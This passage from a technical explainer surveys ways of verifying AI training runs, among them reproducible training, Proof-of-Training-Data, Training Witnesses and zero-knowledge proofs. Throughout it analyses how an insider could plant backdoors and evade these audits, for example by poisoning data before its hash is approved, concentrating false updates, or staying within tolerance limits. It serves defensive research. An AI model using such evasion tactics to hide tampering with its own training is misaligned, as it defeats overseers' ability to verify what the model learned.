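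Gensyn did this by fixing the order of every operation instead of recording how the results rounded. Where types of hardware behave differently, it made them all follow the same rule. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so Gensyn made the other hardware do the same. Its software calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on the machine. It also puts all the training text in a single stream, so changing the number of GPUs affects which GPU loads a passage but not when the model trains on it.

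Gensyn's software hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state at every step. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments. After each restart, the software repeated some steps, and the team compared the new hashes with the old ones. A restart is a convenient moment for an insider to change a file, but this comparison would expose a change that affected the repeated steps.

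The main drawback was slower training. On the same 48 GPUs, standard software processed about 1.14 million tokens a second and Gensyn's processed 217,000, which is 5.2 times slower. Hashing every step lowered Gensyn's rate to 169,000, or 6.7 times slower than the standard software. Gensyn's headline figure of a roughly fivefold slowdown leaves out the hashing, though Gensyn hopes to make hashing add almost no time. A run that normally takes 90 days would take 15 months with a fivefold slowdown.

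One H100 would need more than two years to repeat all of Open-1B's pre-training at the speeds Gensyn measured, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check one step each. The evidence that the steps match comes from Gensyn itself. Gensyn also describes the library that fixes the order of operations as proprietary, so an auditor who uses it is partly trusting the company under audit. The release covers only pre-training, so it doesn't show how to repeat the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

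A company that checks its own runs could avoid much of this overhead by keeping some GPUs of the same type. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes kernels designed to give bit-for-bit identical results in pre-training, post-training and ordinary use, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them for debugging and for studying why training becomes unstable. Large developers may therefore have engineering reasons to build much of what an audit needs. To repeat a run, the developer also has to keep the data order and the way the GPUs combine their results the same.

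### Getting the same answer twice

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model writes its own training examples. To repeat a run exactly, the developer has to get the model to write the same examples again.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model always chose the most probable next token, so chance should have played no part, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

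The cause was mainly batch size. A busy server handles more requests at once, which changes how the kernels divide their sums and occasionally changes which token scores highest. Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which process a request the same way however busy the server is. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and a different number when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel always makes groups of 256, with any remainder in a smaller last group. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

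In a speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one, still 62% longer than with ordinary kernels. The slowdown has since shrunk. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the approach, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for it. *Detent* (2026) describes a system for models spread across several GPUs that is meant to run at nearly normal speed.

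These kernels don't make results identical across all machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the researchers kept the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and division of work between GPUs the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports exact matches across three generations of Nvidia GPU, but only for the model's linear layers. A developer that wants to regenerate a rollout years later should record all these details and keep a machine of the same type.

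### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

One different token can change the rest of a rollout and therefore its score. That score affects the weight update, and the updated model generates the next rollouts. The model also usually chooses tokens partly at random during training, so developers would have to reproduce those random choices too.

Timing causes further differences. To save time, many systems let the training program start an update before every worker has finished its rollouts. The rollouts in each update then depend on how fast each machine ran. To repeat the run, the developer would need a record of which rollouts went into each update, in what order, and which version of the weights generated each one.

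Environments and tools can change as well. A web search may return different pages a week later, and an outside company that hosts a grader may replace it. A program that finishes just within a test's time limit may exceed it on a busier machine. Careful arithmetic can't prevent these differences, so the developer has to save what the tools and graders returned.

Most systems also use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two programs do the same mathematics with different kernels, so one checkpoint behaves like several slightly different models, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) puts it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that two such programs assigned to the same tokens. Most were nearly equal, but in extreme cases one was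 about 2.7 times the other. In one example, the rollout program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the update program would have ended the line with a colon.

Even these small differences can ruin a run. When the researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights using an ordinary rollout program, its average training reward improved at first, then fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, a rollout program they built to match the training program exactly, the reward reached 0.753. In a test on a smaller model without VeXact, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one intended by the update.

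Investigators could easily mistake a collapse like this for sabotage, and a saboteur could pass off deliberate damage as a collapse. If the two programs match exactly, investigators have one fewer innocent explanation to rule out.

Thinking Machines also made its rollout and training programs match, and its training went smoothly. A comparison run that neither matched the programs nor corrected for the difference collapsed partway through. *Detent* lists four systems that now match the two programs this way.

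Matching the two programs within one run doesn't guarantee that a second run will produce the same weights, because the rollouts could still arrive in a different order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the SGLang team and another project, slime, have gone further and made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. But Thinking Machines and the VeXact researchers trained their models on mathematics problems, which are much easier to repeat than tasks in which a model browses the web.

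### Exact repeats, replays and similar models

People use "reproducible" for at least three different achievements, and they give very different protection against tampering.

| Achievement | What a successful result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run exactly | The recorded inputs produce the released weights | The recorded data, code or graders could be harmful |
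| Replaying from stored rollouts | The stored rollouts and scores produce the released weights | Someone could have planted rollouts or changed scores |
| Getting a similar model | The recipe usually produces a model that behaves like this one | The released model could have a backdoor or unrecorded training |

An exact repeat of the training run on a clean machine would almost certainly end with different weights if malware had briefly swapped a grader during the original run, as it swapped a source file at SolarWinds. But if somebody had approved a poisoned dataset, the repeat would use the same data and reproduce the backdoor.

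A mismatch between the original run and the repeat would not prove tampering, because a faulty chip can also produce a wrong number. The developer could run the first step that differed on a third machine. If that result matched the repeat, the developer would know that something had gone wrong in the original run, but not whether it was deliberate.

Replaying from stored rollouts is more practical for reinforcement learning. The developer treats the rollouts and their scores as fixed data and recalculates only the updates, which avoids the problems with random choices, timing and outside tools. The developer has to keep the full rollouts, not just their hashes.

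An insider could defeat the replay by adding a false rollout to the store before training. To catch this, the developer could regenerate a sample of the rollouts from the recorded checkpoint, using batch-invariant kernels and the saved tool responses, and score them with the saved grader. Where a rollout can't be regenerated exactly, the developer could calculate the probability that the checkpoint assigns to the stored text. A rollout that praises a company the model hardly ever mentions might be very improbable. An attacker could avoid detection by choosing rollouts that the model might plausibly have written, but would then have less control over what the model learned.

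Many researchers only want a rerun to produce a similar model. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026), for instance, gives a hash of its data and the exact versions of 129 software packages, but does not claim that a rerun would match bit for bit. The researchers trained each version of their model with three seeds and looked for effects that appeared in all three. This is a sensible check on a scientific result, but it gives little protection against a backdoor, because tests without the trigger would miss it.

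Investigators can learn more from similar models once they know what misbehaviour to look for. They could train several from the recorded inputs, each with a different seed, and test them all. If every one misbehaves, the cause is probably in the record. If none does, investigators should suspect that the released model went through something the record leaves out.

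## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking a record by replaying parts of the run

Repeating a whole training run costs at least as much as the original, so few developers could afford to check every model this way. A cheaper method is to replay a few short stretches and see whether each one leads from one saved checkpoint to the next. The *verifier*, who does this check, might be an outside auditor or a security team inside the company. The trainer has to convince the verifier that the recorded data and settings produced the released weights.

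### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea mainly for disputes over stolen models. A thief may have the finished weights, but only the real owner has the checkpoints saved during training.

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples.
2. The verifier loads one of the checkpoints and repeats the training up to the next one, using the recorded examples.
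3. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the saved ones. Rounding makes even honest replays differ a little, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set limit.

Jia and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. When they repeated an entire run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order, the new model ended up 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was only about 0.1% of that distance. So a verifier can check a short stretch even if the whole run can't be reproduced. Their less technical account, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), sets the limit on error at about 1% of the distance between two independently trained models.

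The verifier also has to check where the run started. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test can show whether they look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so does any model it was built on.

To save work, the verifier replays only the largest one or two updates in each pass through the data. This makes sense against a thief, who has to fake a long history with little compute and will probably leave big jumps between checkpoints. It is much less suited to catching an insider planting a backdoor, who could keep the poisoned updates small, knowing the verifier would not replay them.

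Other researchers later found ways to forge proofs that pass the check with less work than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026). Even without these forgeries, Proof-of-Learning would guarantee only that faking a run takes as much work as training a model. Somebody who wanted to plant a goal in a frontier model might well be willing to do that much work.

### A seed made from the data

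Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder target, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The proof should hold up against any forger with a realistic amount of computing power, however much the forger is willing to spend. They don't claim to have reached this target, but they offer a set of tests for others to try to break.

The trainer gives the verifier a *training transcript*, which consists of the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Suppose an insider has trained a model on poisoned data and wants a transcript that leads to the same weights but contains only clean data. In the crudest forgery, the insider would claim that the run started from the finished weights. A better forgery would use starting weights that look random but are close to the finished ones. The insider could also slightly alter clean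 examples so that each update pushes the weights in the desired direction.

Choi and colleagues block these forgeries by taking away the trainer's choice of starting weights and data order. Both come from a random seed, and the seed comes from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, *H* is a hash function, and ∘ means joining values end to end. The trainer picks the number *r*, which allows several runs on the same data. Public programs then turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order become a *held-out set*, which the model never trains on.

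The forger has to know the weights at a given point in the run to design an example that pushes them in a certain direction. But changing even one bit of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. The weights at that point would then differ from the ones the forger designed the example for.

This would also expose an insider who trained on a poisoned dataset and later handed over a clean copy, which the workflow for Intel's Atlas tool might allow. The clean copy would give a different seed even if only one document differed. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from an earlier model, so the seed could fix only the order of the training data.

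The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its rollouts during the run and nobody can hash them beforehand.

### Testing what the model has just seen

The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints came from training on the claimed data in the claimed order. Replaying everything would take too much compute, so Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an advantage that fades as it trains on other text.

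They define the *memorisation* of a passage *d* by a model with weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on the held-out set − error on *d*

and the *memorisation delta* as the change in this value from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that between two checkpoints the average error on the held-out set falls from 3.20 to 3.18, while the error on one passage falls from 3.25 to 3.10. The passage's memorisation, which is the average error minus the passage's error, rises from −0.05 to 0.08, so the delta is 0.13. The subtraction removes the effect of the model getting better at language in general.

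A single passage proves little, because some passages are easier to learn than others. The verifier takes a random sample of the passages the trainer claims to have used between the two checkpoints, and compares their deltas with the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order is false, about half should be above the median. If 560 of 1,000 are above it, the order is probably right, since this would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

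A similar test puts an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the trainer could have skipped. The verifier finds the delta that separates the lowest tenth of the held-out passages from the rest, then counts how many claimed passages fall below it. Skipped passages should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall below that delta. If 1% of the claimed passages do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 10% of them. If 6% do, the trainer may have skipped up to 60%, and the verifier should replay that stretch of the run.

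Checking 1% of the passages in this way costs about 1.3% as much as training the model. Any replays cost extra.

### Which fakes the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for checking frontier models. It weakened towards the end of training, when each update is smaller, and in the smallest Pythia model it became hard to see.

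They then faked parts of the GPT-2 record in four ways.

| Fake | What the trainer did | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of text from before the switch |
| Interpolation | Made up checkpoints by averaging two sets of weights | No memorisation of the claimed text |
| Subtraction | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the claimed text | Too many claimed passages with low deltas |
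| Addition | Slipped undeclared text into one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by a replay |

Adding unrecorded data is the most relevant to planted goals, and it was the hardest to catch. The memorisation tests did not detect the added data, because the verifier can test only passages it knows about. The change in the weights did stand out when the researchers added 50% more web text to a segment, or 5% more text of a different kind, from GitHub. Replaying the segment then confirmed that the record was incomplete.

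A backdoor may need far less text than that. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so an extra 5% was nearly 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would come to about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times less. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. They also suggest that a trainer might hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

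The memorisation test might be more useful once investigators have a suspect file. If they found a few hundred strange documents in an employee's directory, they could calculate their deltas at every checkpoint. A sharp rise at one checkpoint would suggest that the model had trained on the documents just before it, even if they appear nowhere in the record. Choi and colleagues didn't test this, and a few hundred documents might give too faint a signal, but it would take little effort to try.

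### How much of the run to replay

Suppose the verifier replays a fraction *p* of the steps, chosen at random, and *k* steps are false. Each false step has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one if the verifier replays 1% | If the verifier replays 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
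| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 459 | 99% | Practically 100% |

A verifier who replays only 1% of a long run will almost certainly catch a trainer who skipped half of it to save money, but will probably miss an insider who needed to falsify only one step.

The formula treats the steps as separate draws, but a verifier replays whole segments between checkpoints. An insider who crowded 100 false steps into one segment would be no more likely to be caught than with a single false step. In the GPT-2 run, a verifier who replayed one random segment would have a one in 18 chance of choosing the segment with the false steps. More frequent checkpoints would force the insider to spread false steps over more segments, but saving a two-terabyte checkpoint at all 18,000 steps would require 36 petabytes of storage.

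Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on networks with at most about 500,000 weights. They faked the last part of each run by submitting the same checkpoint repeatedly, then replayed ten random segments. When a tenth of the run was faked, at most 35% of the faked runs should have passed, by the same calculation as for sampling poisoned documents, but between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network. When half of the run was faked, none passed. But if someone tampered with one segment, for instance to plant a backdoor, the verifier would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of replaying it.

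The insider also mustn't know which segments the verifier will choose. Nguyen and colleagues describe a verifier who reveals the choices one at a time during the run. An insider who knows there will be ten choices can wait for the tenth and then tamper freely. The trainer should therefore submit the hashes of all the checkpoints before the verifier draws any segments. Ideally, the verifier draws them using a random number that nobody could have known in advance.

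The verifier must also check that the segments connect. Otherwise, a trainer could submit genuine segments from an honest run and release a model from a different run. Comparing hashes is enough to confirm that the end of each segment matches the start of the next, and that the end of the last segment matches the released model.

Replays would be too costly for some developers even at these rates. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose replaying only occasionally and relying mostly on quick tests of the model's behaviour throughout the run.

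### Tampering that fits within the limit

Choosing the right segment helps only if the verifier then notices the tampering. As with repeats of a whole run, an insider can try to keep the changes within the accepted distance. Reducing the comparison to a single distance makes this easier, because a large change to a few weights can go unnoticed among tiny differences in millions of others.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. The verifier first runs honest training on several types of GPU to measure how much the gradients normally differ. It then sets separate limits for small, typical and large differences, so that it can detect a few very large ones even when the average is normal.

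Su and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the limits and pushed selected predictions as far as the limits allowed. The attacks never succeeded against the team's own method, but they succeeded against both Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data in at least one setting. The team's method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals when the data and settings matched those used to set the limits, and up to 1.1% when the limits came from a different dataset.

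These are good results, but they come from the people who designed the method. The largest model had about 4 billion weights, and in the main test the researchers checked only about 25 million of them. They also left out attacks on the *optimizer state*, the running averages that many training programs use to decide how far to move each weight.

A developer whose training is bitwise reproducible doesn't need to allow for any difference between the original run and the replay, so an insider couldn't hide a small change in a replayed segment.

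### Proof-of-Training-Steps

The methods described so far usually check a run after it has finished. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks each step as it happens, to catch backdoors before any more training builds on them.

The trainer and the auditor start with the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step, then reports the new weights and the batch of examples it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step on that batch, but updates only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. If the auditor's version of this layer differs too much from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the step.

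The auditor saves time by leaving the other layers alone. A training step runs the examples forward through the model, then works backwards from the last layer to calculate how each weight should change. The auditor still has to run the forward part but can stop near the start of the backward part. In the best case, checking a step took about a third as long as training it.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method while fine-tuning four small models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), Falcon 3 (1 billion), and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion). They used two kinds of backdoor, both activated by a trigger in the request. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones.

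The refusal backdoor was easier to plant. When a quarter of the batch was poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of requests with the trigger, but also 15% to 46% of ordinary requests without it, which users would soon have noticed. When a tenth was poisoned, the models refused 16% to 56% of requests with the trigger and 6% to 11% without it.

To measure detection, Seddik and colleagues divided the auditor's distance from a dishonest trainer by its distance from an honest one. A ratio near 1 means the auditor can't tell the two apart. For most of the models, the ratio rose clearly when a tenth of the batch was poisoned. For Llama, it rose clearly only when about half the batch was poisoned, unless the auditor also updated a few of the layers before the last. Secret extra steps were easier to detect. Three unreported poisoned steps produced a distance more than three times as large as a single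 poisoned step did.

These ratios don't show how often an auditor with a fixed limit would catch an attack or accuse an honest trainer, and Seddik and colleagues don't report either rate. False alarms matter a great deal because the auditor may check thousands of steps. If the limit wrongly rejected one honest step in 1,000, a run of 18,000 steps would produce about 18 false accusations.

The method also assumes that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware. The auditor has to check one step at a time, because the layers it doesn't update get further out of date with each step. In the tests, detection got worse when the auditor checked several steps together. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged. The researchers didn't try it on pre-training, reinforcement learning or large models, and the smallest share of poisoned data they tested was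 a tenth of a batch.

The method detects examples that the trainer didn't declare, although Seddik and colleagues present it as a way to detect backdoors. An auditor who received the poisoned batch would calculate the same update as the trainer and accept it.

### A true record of a poisoned run

Suppose a developer collects ten million documents for a training run, and an employee adds 250 poisoned ones before anyone hashes the dataset. The hash covers all 10,000,250 documents. The developer approves it, calculates the seed from it, and trains the model as planned. Later, a verifier replays every step and gets the same weights. The memorisation test shows that the model trained on the documents in the record, including the poisoned ones. The proof correctly passes because the record is true, even though the model has a backdoor.

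Better replaying would not change this result. Su and colleagues accept the dataset as the model's owner supplies it, so any poison already in it is part of the approved procedure. Nguyen and colleagues likewise check that a run followed its published plan, but not how that plan was chosen.

What a proof can catch therefore depends on when the insider acts and what the insider changes.

| What the insider does | What the verifier finds |
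|---|---|
| Poisons the dataset before the developer approves its hash | Nothing, because the run matches the record |
| Feeds the run a few undeclared examples | A mismatch, if the verifier replays the right segment and the change exceeds the limit |
| Trains on a poisoned dataset and submits a clean one | The wrong data order, because the clean dataset gives a different seed |
| Gives the finished model extra training without recording it | A released model whose hash doesn't match the last checkpoint |

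A careful insider would choose the first option if possible. It requires no tampering with the run, and the proof may help hide the poison, because people who hear that a model "passed verification" may assume that somebody checked the data for it.

The proof is still useful to people who review the data. An insider could otherwise give them a clean copy of the dataset while training the model on another. With the proof, reviewers can be fairly confident that the model trained on most of what they are reading, although a small undeclared addition could still be missing. If they find the 250 documents, they can also use the data order to work out when the model saw each one and identify the last checkpoint before the first of them.

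## Training Witnesses: certifying each update as it happens

Replaying parts of a finished run requires saved checkpoints, the training data and a verifier with GPUs. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system does the replays during the run instead. A program on the trainer's machine writes a signed record of every update and immediately repeats a few of the updates. The records form a certificate, which a verifier can check on one processor core without seeing the training text. The system works only if the trainer cannot alter the program.

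Liu and Sharma built the system mainly for academic research, for instance to show that a model was never trained on its test questions. A company could use the same certificate to show that nobody had trained a model on undeclared data.

### One update, step by step

Before training starts, the program signs a first record with hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the *update function*, which is the code that turns the current weights and a batch of data into new weights. It then handles each update as follows.

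1. It hashes the batch, the optimizer state and a *fingerprint* of the weights, which is a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them.
2. The trainer carries out the update, and the program records the new fingerprint and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The program calculates a random-looking number from these records, the previous record and a secret. If the number falls below a set limit, the program replays the update. In the main tests, it replayed 1% of updates.
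4. For a replay, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state and applies the declared update function to the declared batch. It compares the resulting fingerprint and the whole optimizer state with the trainer's, and also compares one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record together with the hash of the previous one, which makes the records a hash chain. It then derives a new signing key from the old one, so that anyone who steals the key later can't use it to forge earlier records.

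The trainer must commit to the result of each update before anyone knows whether the program will replay it. The program chooses at random, separately for each update, so an insider gains nothing by grouping false updates together. Grouping them could help if a verifier replayed whole segments instead.

The replay happens immediately, so the trainer doesn't have to store a checkpoint for every step. The program keeps a temporary copy of the optimizer state and recovers the earlier weights by subtracting the update. Running the replay on the same hardware also avoids the differences between GPU types that make later replays inexact.

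For each batch, the program also stores a simple hash of every sequence of tokens of a certain length. An investigator who found a suspicious document could hash its text the same way and search the certificate for a match. This would show which update used the document, or that no update had declared it. Any sequence containing a changed word would fail to match, so the investigator would need something close to the original file.

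### Why a hidden change must touch many weights

Liu and Sharma call the fingerprint "behavioral", but the program calculates it from the weights alone, without giving the model any text. Suppose a weight matrix *W* has *n* columns. The program multiplies it by a fixed random matrix *Q* with *n* rows and only *l* columns, so the product *WQ* has *l* numbers for each row of *n* weights.

In the smallest example, a row has two weights, and the fingerprint is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Raising the first weight by 4 adds 2.4 to the fingerprint. An insider could cancel this by lowering the second weight by 3, but couldn't hide a change to one weight alone. When the fingerprint has *l* numbers per row, the insider must satisfy *l* equations at once. Because *Q* is random, this almost certainly requires changing at least *l* + 1 weights in the row.

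An undeclared change therefore either alters the fingerprint or touches at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it affects. The more weights it touches, the more likely the spot check in step 4 is to land on one of them. Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of catching a change that leaves the fingerprint intact is at least about

*p* × *G* / *N*

where *p* is the chance of a replay, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *G* is the smallest number of weights that such a change could have touched.

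This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights in rows of 2,000, and the fingerprint keeps 20 numbers per row. A hidden change to one row needs to touch only 21 weights, so the guaranteed chance of detecting it is about one in 10 billion. Even if the change touched 21 weights in every row, that chance would be only about one in 9,500.

Ordinary poisoning is easier to catch than a change designed to evade the fingerprint. Training on an undeclared document alters many weights and usually the optimizer state, so replaying that update should expose it. But the program has to select that update for replay. If it doesn't, it records the fingerprint of the tampered weights as the correct result, and every later record builds on it. Fingerprints can show only that each update started where the last one ended, so a replay is needed to show that an update was computed as declared.

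An insider who needs only one false update therefore has a 99% chance of avoiding detection. A single false update might be enough for a direct edit like Microsoft Research's, which changed fewer than ten neurons.

### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma trained models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. They added undeclared text to the training data, removed declared text and substituted one for the other, while the program replayed 1% of updates. When they tampered with as much text as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the program caught all three kinds of tampering almost every time. This is a considerable improvement on the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues, which could not reliably detect added text.

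However, the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which gave the program many chances to catch it. If an insider put each of 250 poisoned documents in a different update, the program would have a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those updates. Putting 25 documents in each of ten updates would reduce that chance to below 10%. The poison might work less well in so few updates, but an insider could test that beforehand.

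Liu and Sharma also attacked the fingerprint directly. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million weights and adjusted it to change its predictions on one set of short passages, while trying to preserve its fingerprint and its predictions on another set. In one version, they allowed only changes that would leave the fingerprint exactly the same if computers didn't round numbers. The fingerprint still revealed the alteration in every altered model they report.

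Rounding probably explains this result, since exact arithmetic would have hidden the changes. A more careful attacker might be able to correct for the rounding, and Liu and Sharma claim security only against "trivial" attacks of this kind. The certificate also protects the released model with an ordinary hash of its weights, which any substitution would change. Between updates, hashing all the weights would take too long, so the fingerprint is the only check against substitution.

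The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs. Certification increased its memory use by at most 11% and its training time by at most 19%, which would add at most 5.7 days to a 30-day run. Gensyn's fully repeatable training took about five times as long as ordinary training, but it let outsiders repeat any step on their own hardware. Liu and Sharma measured their overheads over 100 million tokens, about 0.25% of what a model of this size would need at 20 tokens per weight, and didn't test the crashes and restarts of a run that lasts for months.

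The security argument holds only if the trainer gets one attempt at each run. If restarts were unrestricted, a trainer could abandon a run whenever the program chose a false update for replay, then try again. A frontier developer would need a way to resume after a hardware failure without giving an insider extra attempts.

### Trusting the program on the trainer's machine

The practical version of the system depends on *white-box cryptography*, which tries to hide a secret inside a program from someone who controls the computer and can watch the program run. Anyone who extracted the secret could sign false records. They could also predict whether the program would replay a given update, and tamper only with the ones it would skip.

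Liu and Sharma tested the software by giving it to Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and telling it to forge a convincing certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and a single AI agent's failure is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do with months to work. The program also shares part of its working environment with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as "best-effort".

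A company worried about its own staff could rely less on obfuscation and run the program in a protected virtual machine, as in Atlas. It could put a team with no access to the training code in charge of the program and give an outside auditor copies of the records.

The update function is another weak point because the trainer can keep it secret and give the verifier only its hash. Somebody could hide training examples inside the function instead of declaring them as data. The program measures the function's size to prevent this, but 250 poisoned documents like those Souly and colleagues used would fit in less than two megabytes. A size limit would have to be very tight to exclude them, so somebody trustworthy should also read the code.

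The certificate doesn't rule out a backdoor in the starting weights either. The verifier receives those weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer couldn't hide unlimited information in them without inspection revealing it. But a backdoor contains very little information, and inspection often misses it.

### Proving an update without showing it

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a program on the trainer's machine. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for training, which shows that a model was trained correctly on a particular dataset and reveals nothing else about either. The trainer must first commit to the dataset, for instance by publishing a hash, so that nobody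 can swap it later.

These proofs are practical only because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a trainer claims that multiplying two matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*:

| *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks a random list of numbers, *r*, such as (1, 2), and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. Here *Br* is (17, 23), so *A*(*Br*) is (63, 143), which equals *Cr*. If the trainer had changed the 50 to 51, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying *A* by *B* the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes three million. A zero-knowledge proof adds cryptography that hides the matrices from the verifier.

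The check works only with exact arithmetic, because a GPU's rounding could make even an honest trainer fail it. Most systems therefore convert the weights to whole numbers before training or proving. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU would normally do.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, reported one of the first such systems for networks with millions of weights. It took less than a second to prove each update to an eight-layer image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on batches of 64 images. The method hid the data and the weights but not the network's structure or the training settings, which the company and the verifier had to agree on beforehand. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this as a general feature of such proofs and notes that companies often treat their training procedure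 as a trade secret.

Researchers moved on to language models through LoRA fine-tuning, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls the natural starting point because it changes only a small addition to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs that take 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update for 2,048-token passages, depending on the size of the addition. The software combines the proofs for all the updates into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. One pass through the paper's main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 updates. Proving them one after another would take 15 to 27 hours.

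These are the developers' own figures. The method has two weaknesses against planted goals. First, it approximates some operations and accepts results within a set tolerance, which an insider might exploit, as in other inexact replays. Second, its proofs that training kept to quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples, rely on labels in the dataset, and whoever wrote a poisoned example could label it "general".

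### Measured costs and projected ones

A frontier pre-training run is far larger. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) cite an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. They propose a design that they think would raise the cost by only 2% to 10%.

The trainer would publish hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and separate devices would hash the traffic between machines. An auditor would pick numbers at random from these results and ask for proof that the declared calculation produced them. The proof would follow the GPU's actual rounding, so the trainer wouldn't have to convert the model to whole numbers. With 4,605 random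 picks, an auditor would almost certainly catch a false calculation that affected at least 1% of the results.

The researchers have measured only a small part of the overhead. On a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs, making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% for passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for passages of 8,192. Most of the other overhead figures are calculations for a model with 405 billion weights. They leave out a further slowdown, perhaps 6% to 10%, when a model's layers are split between GPUs in the same machine, which the researchers hope to eliminate with new software.

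| System | Model size | What it checks | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
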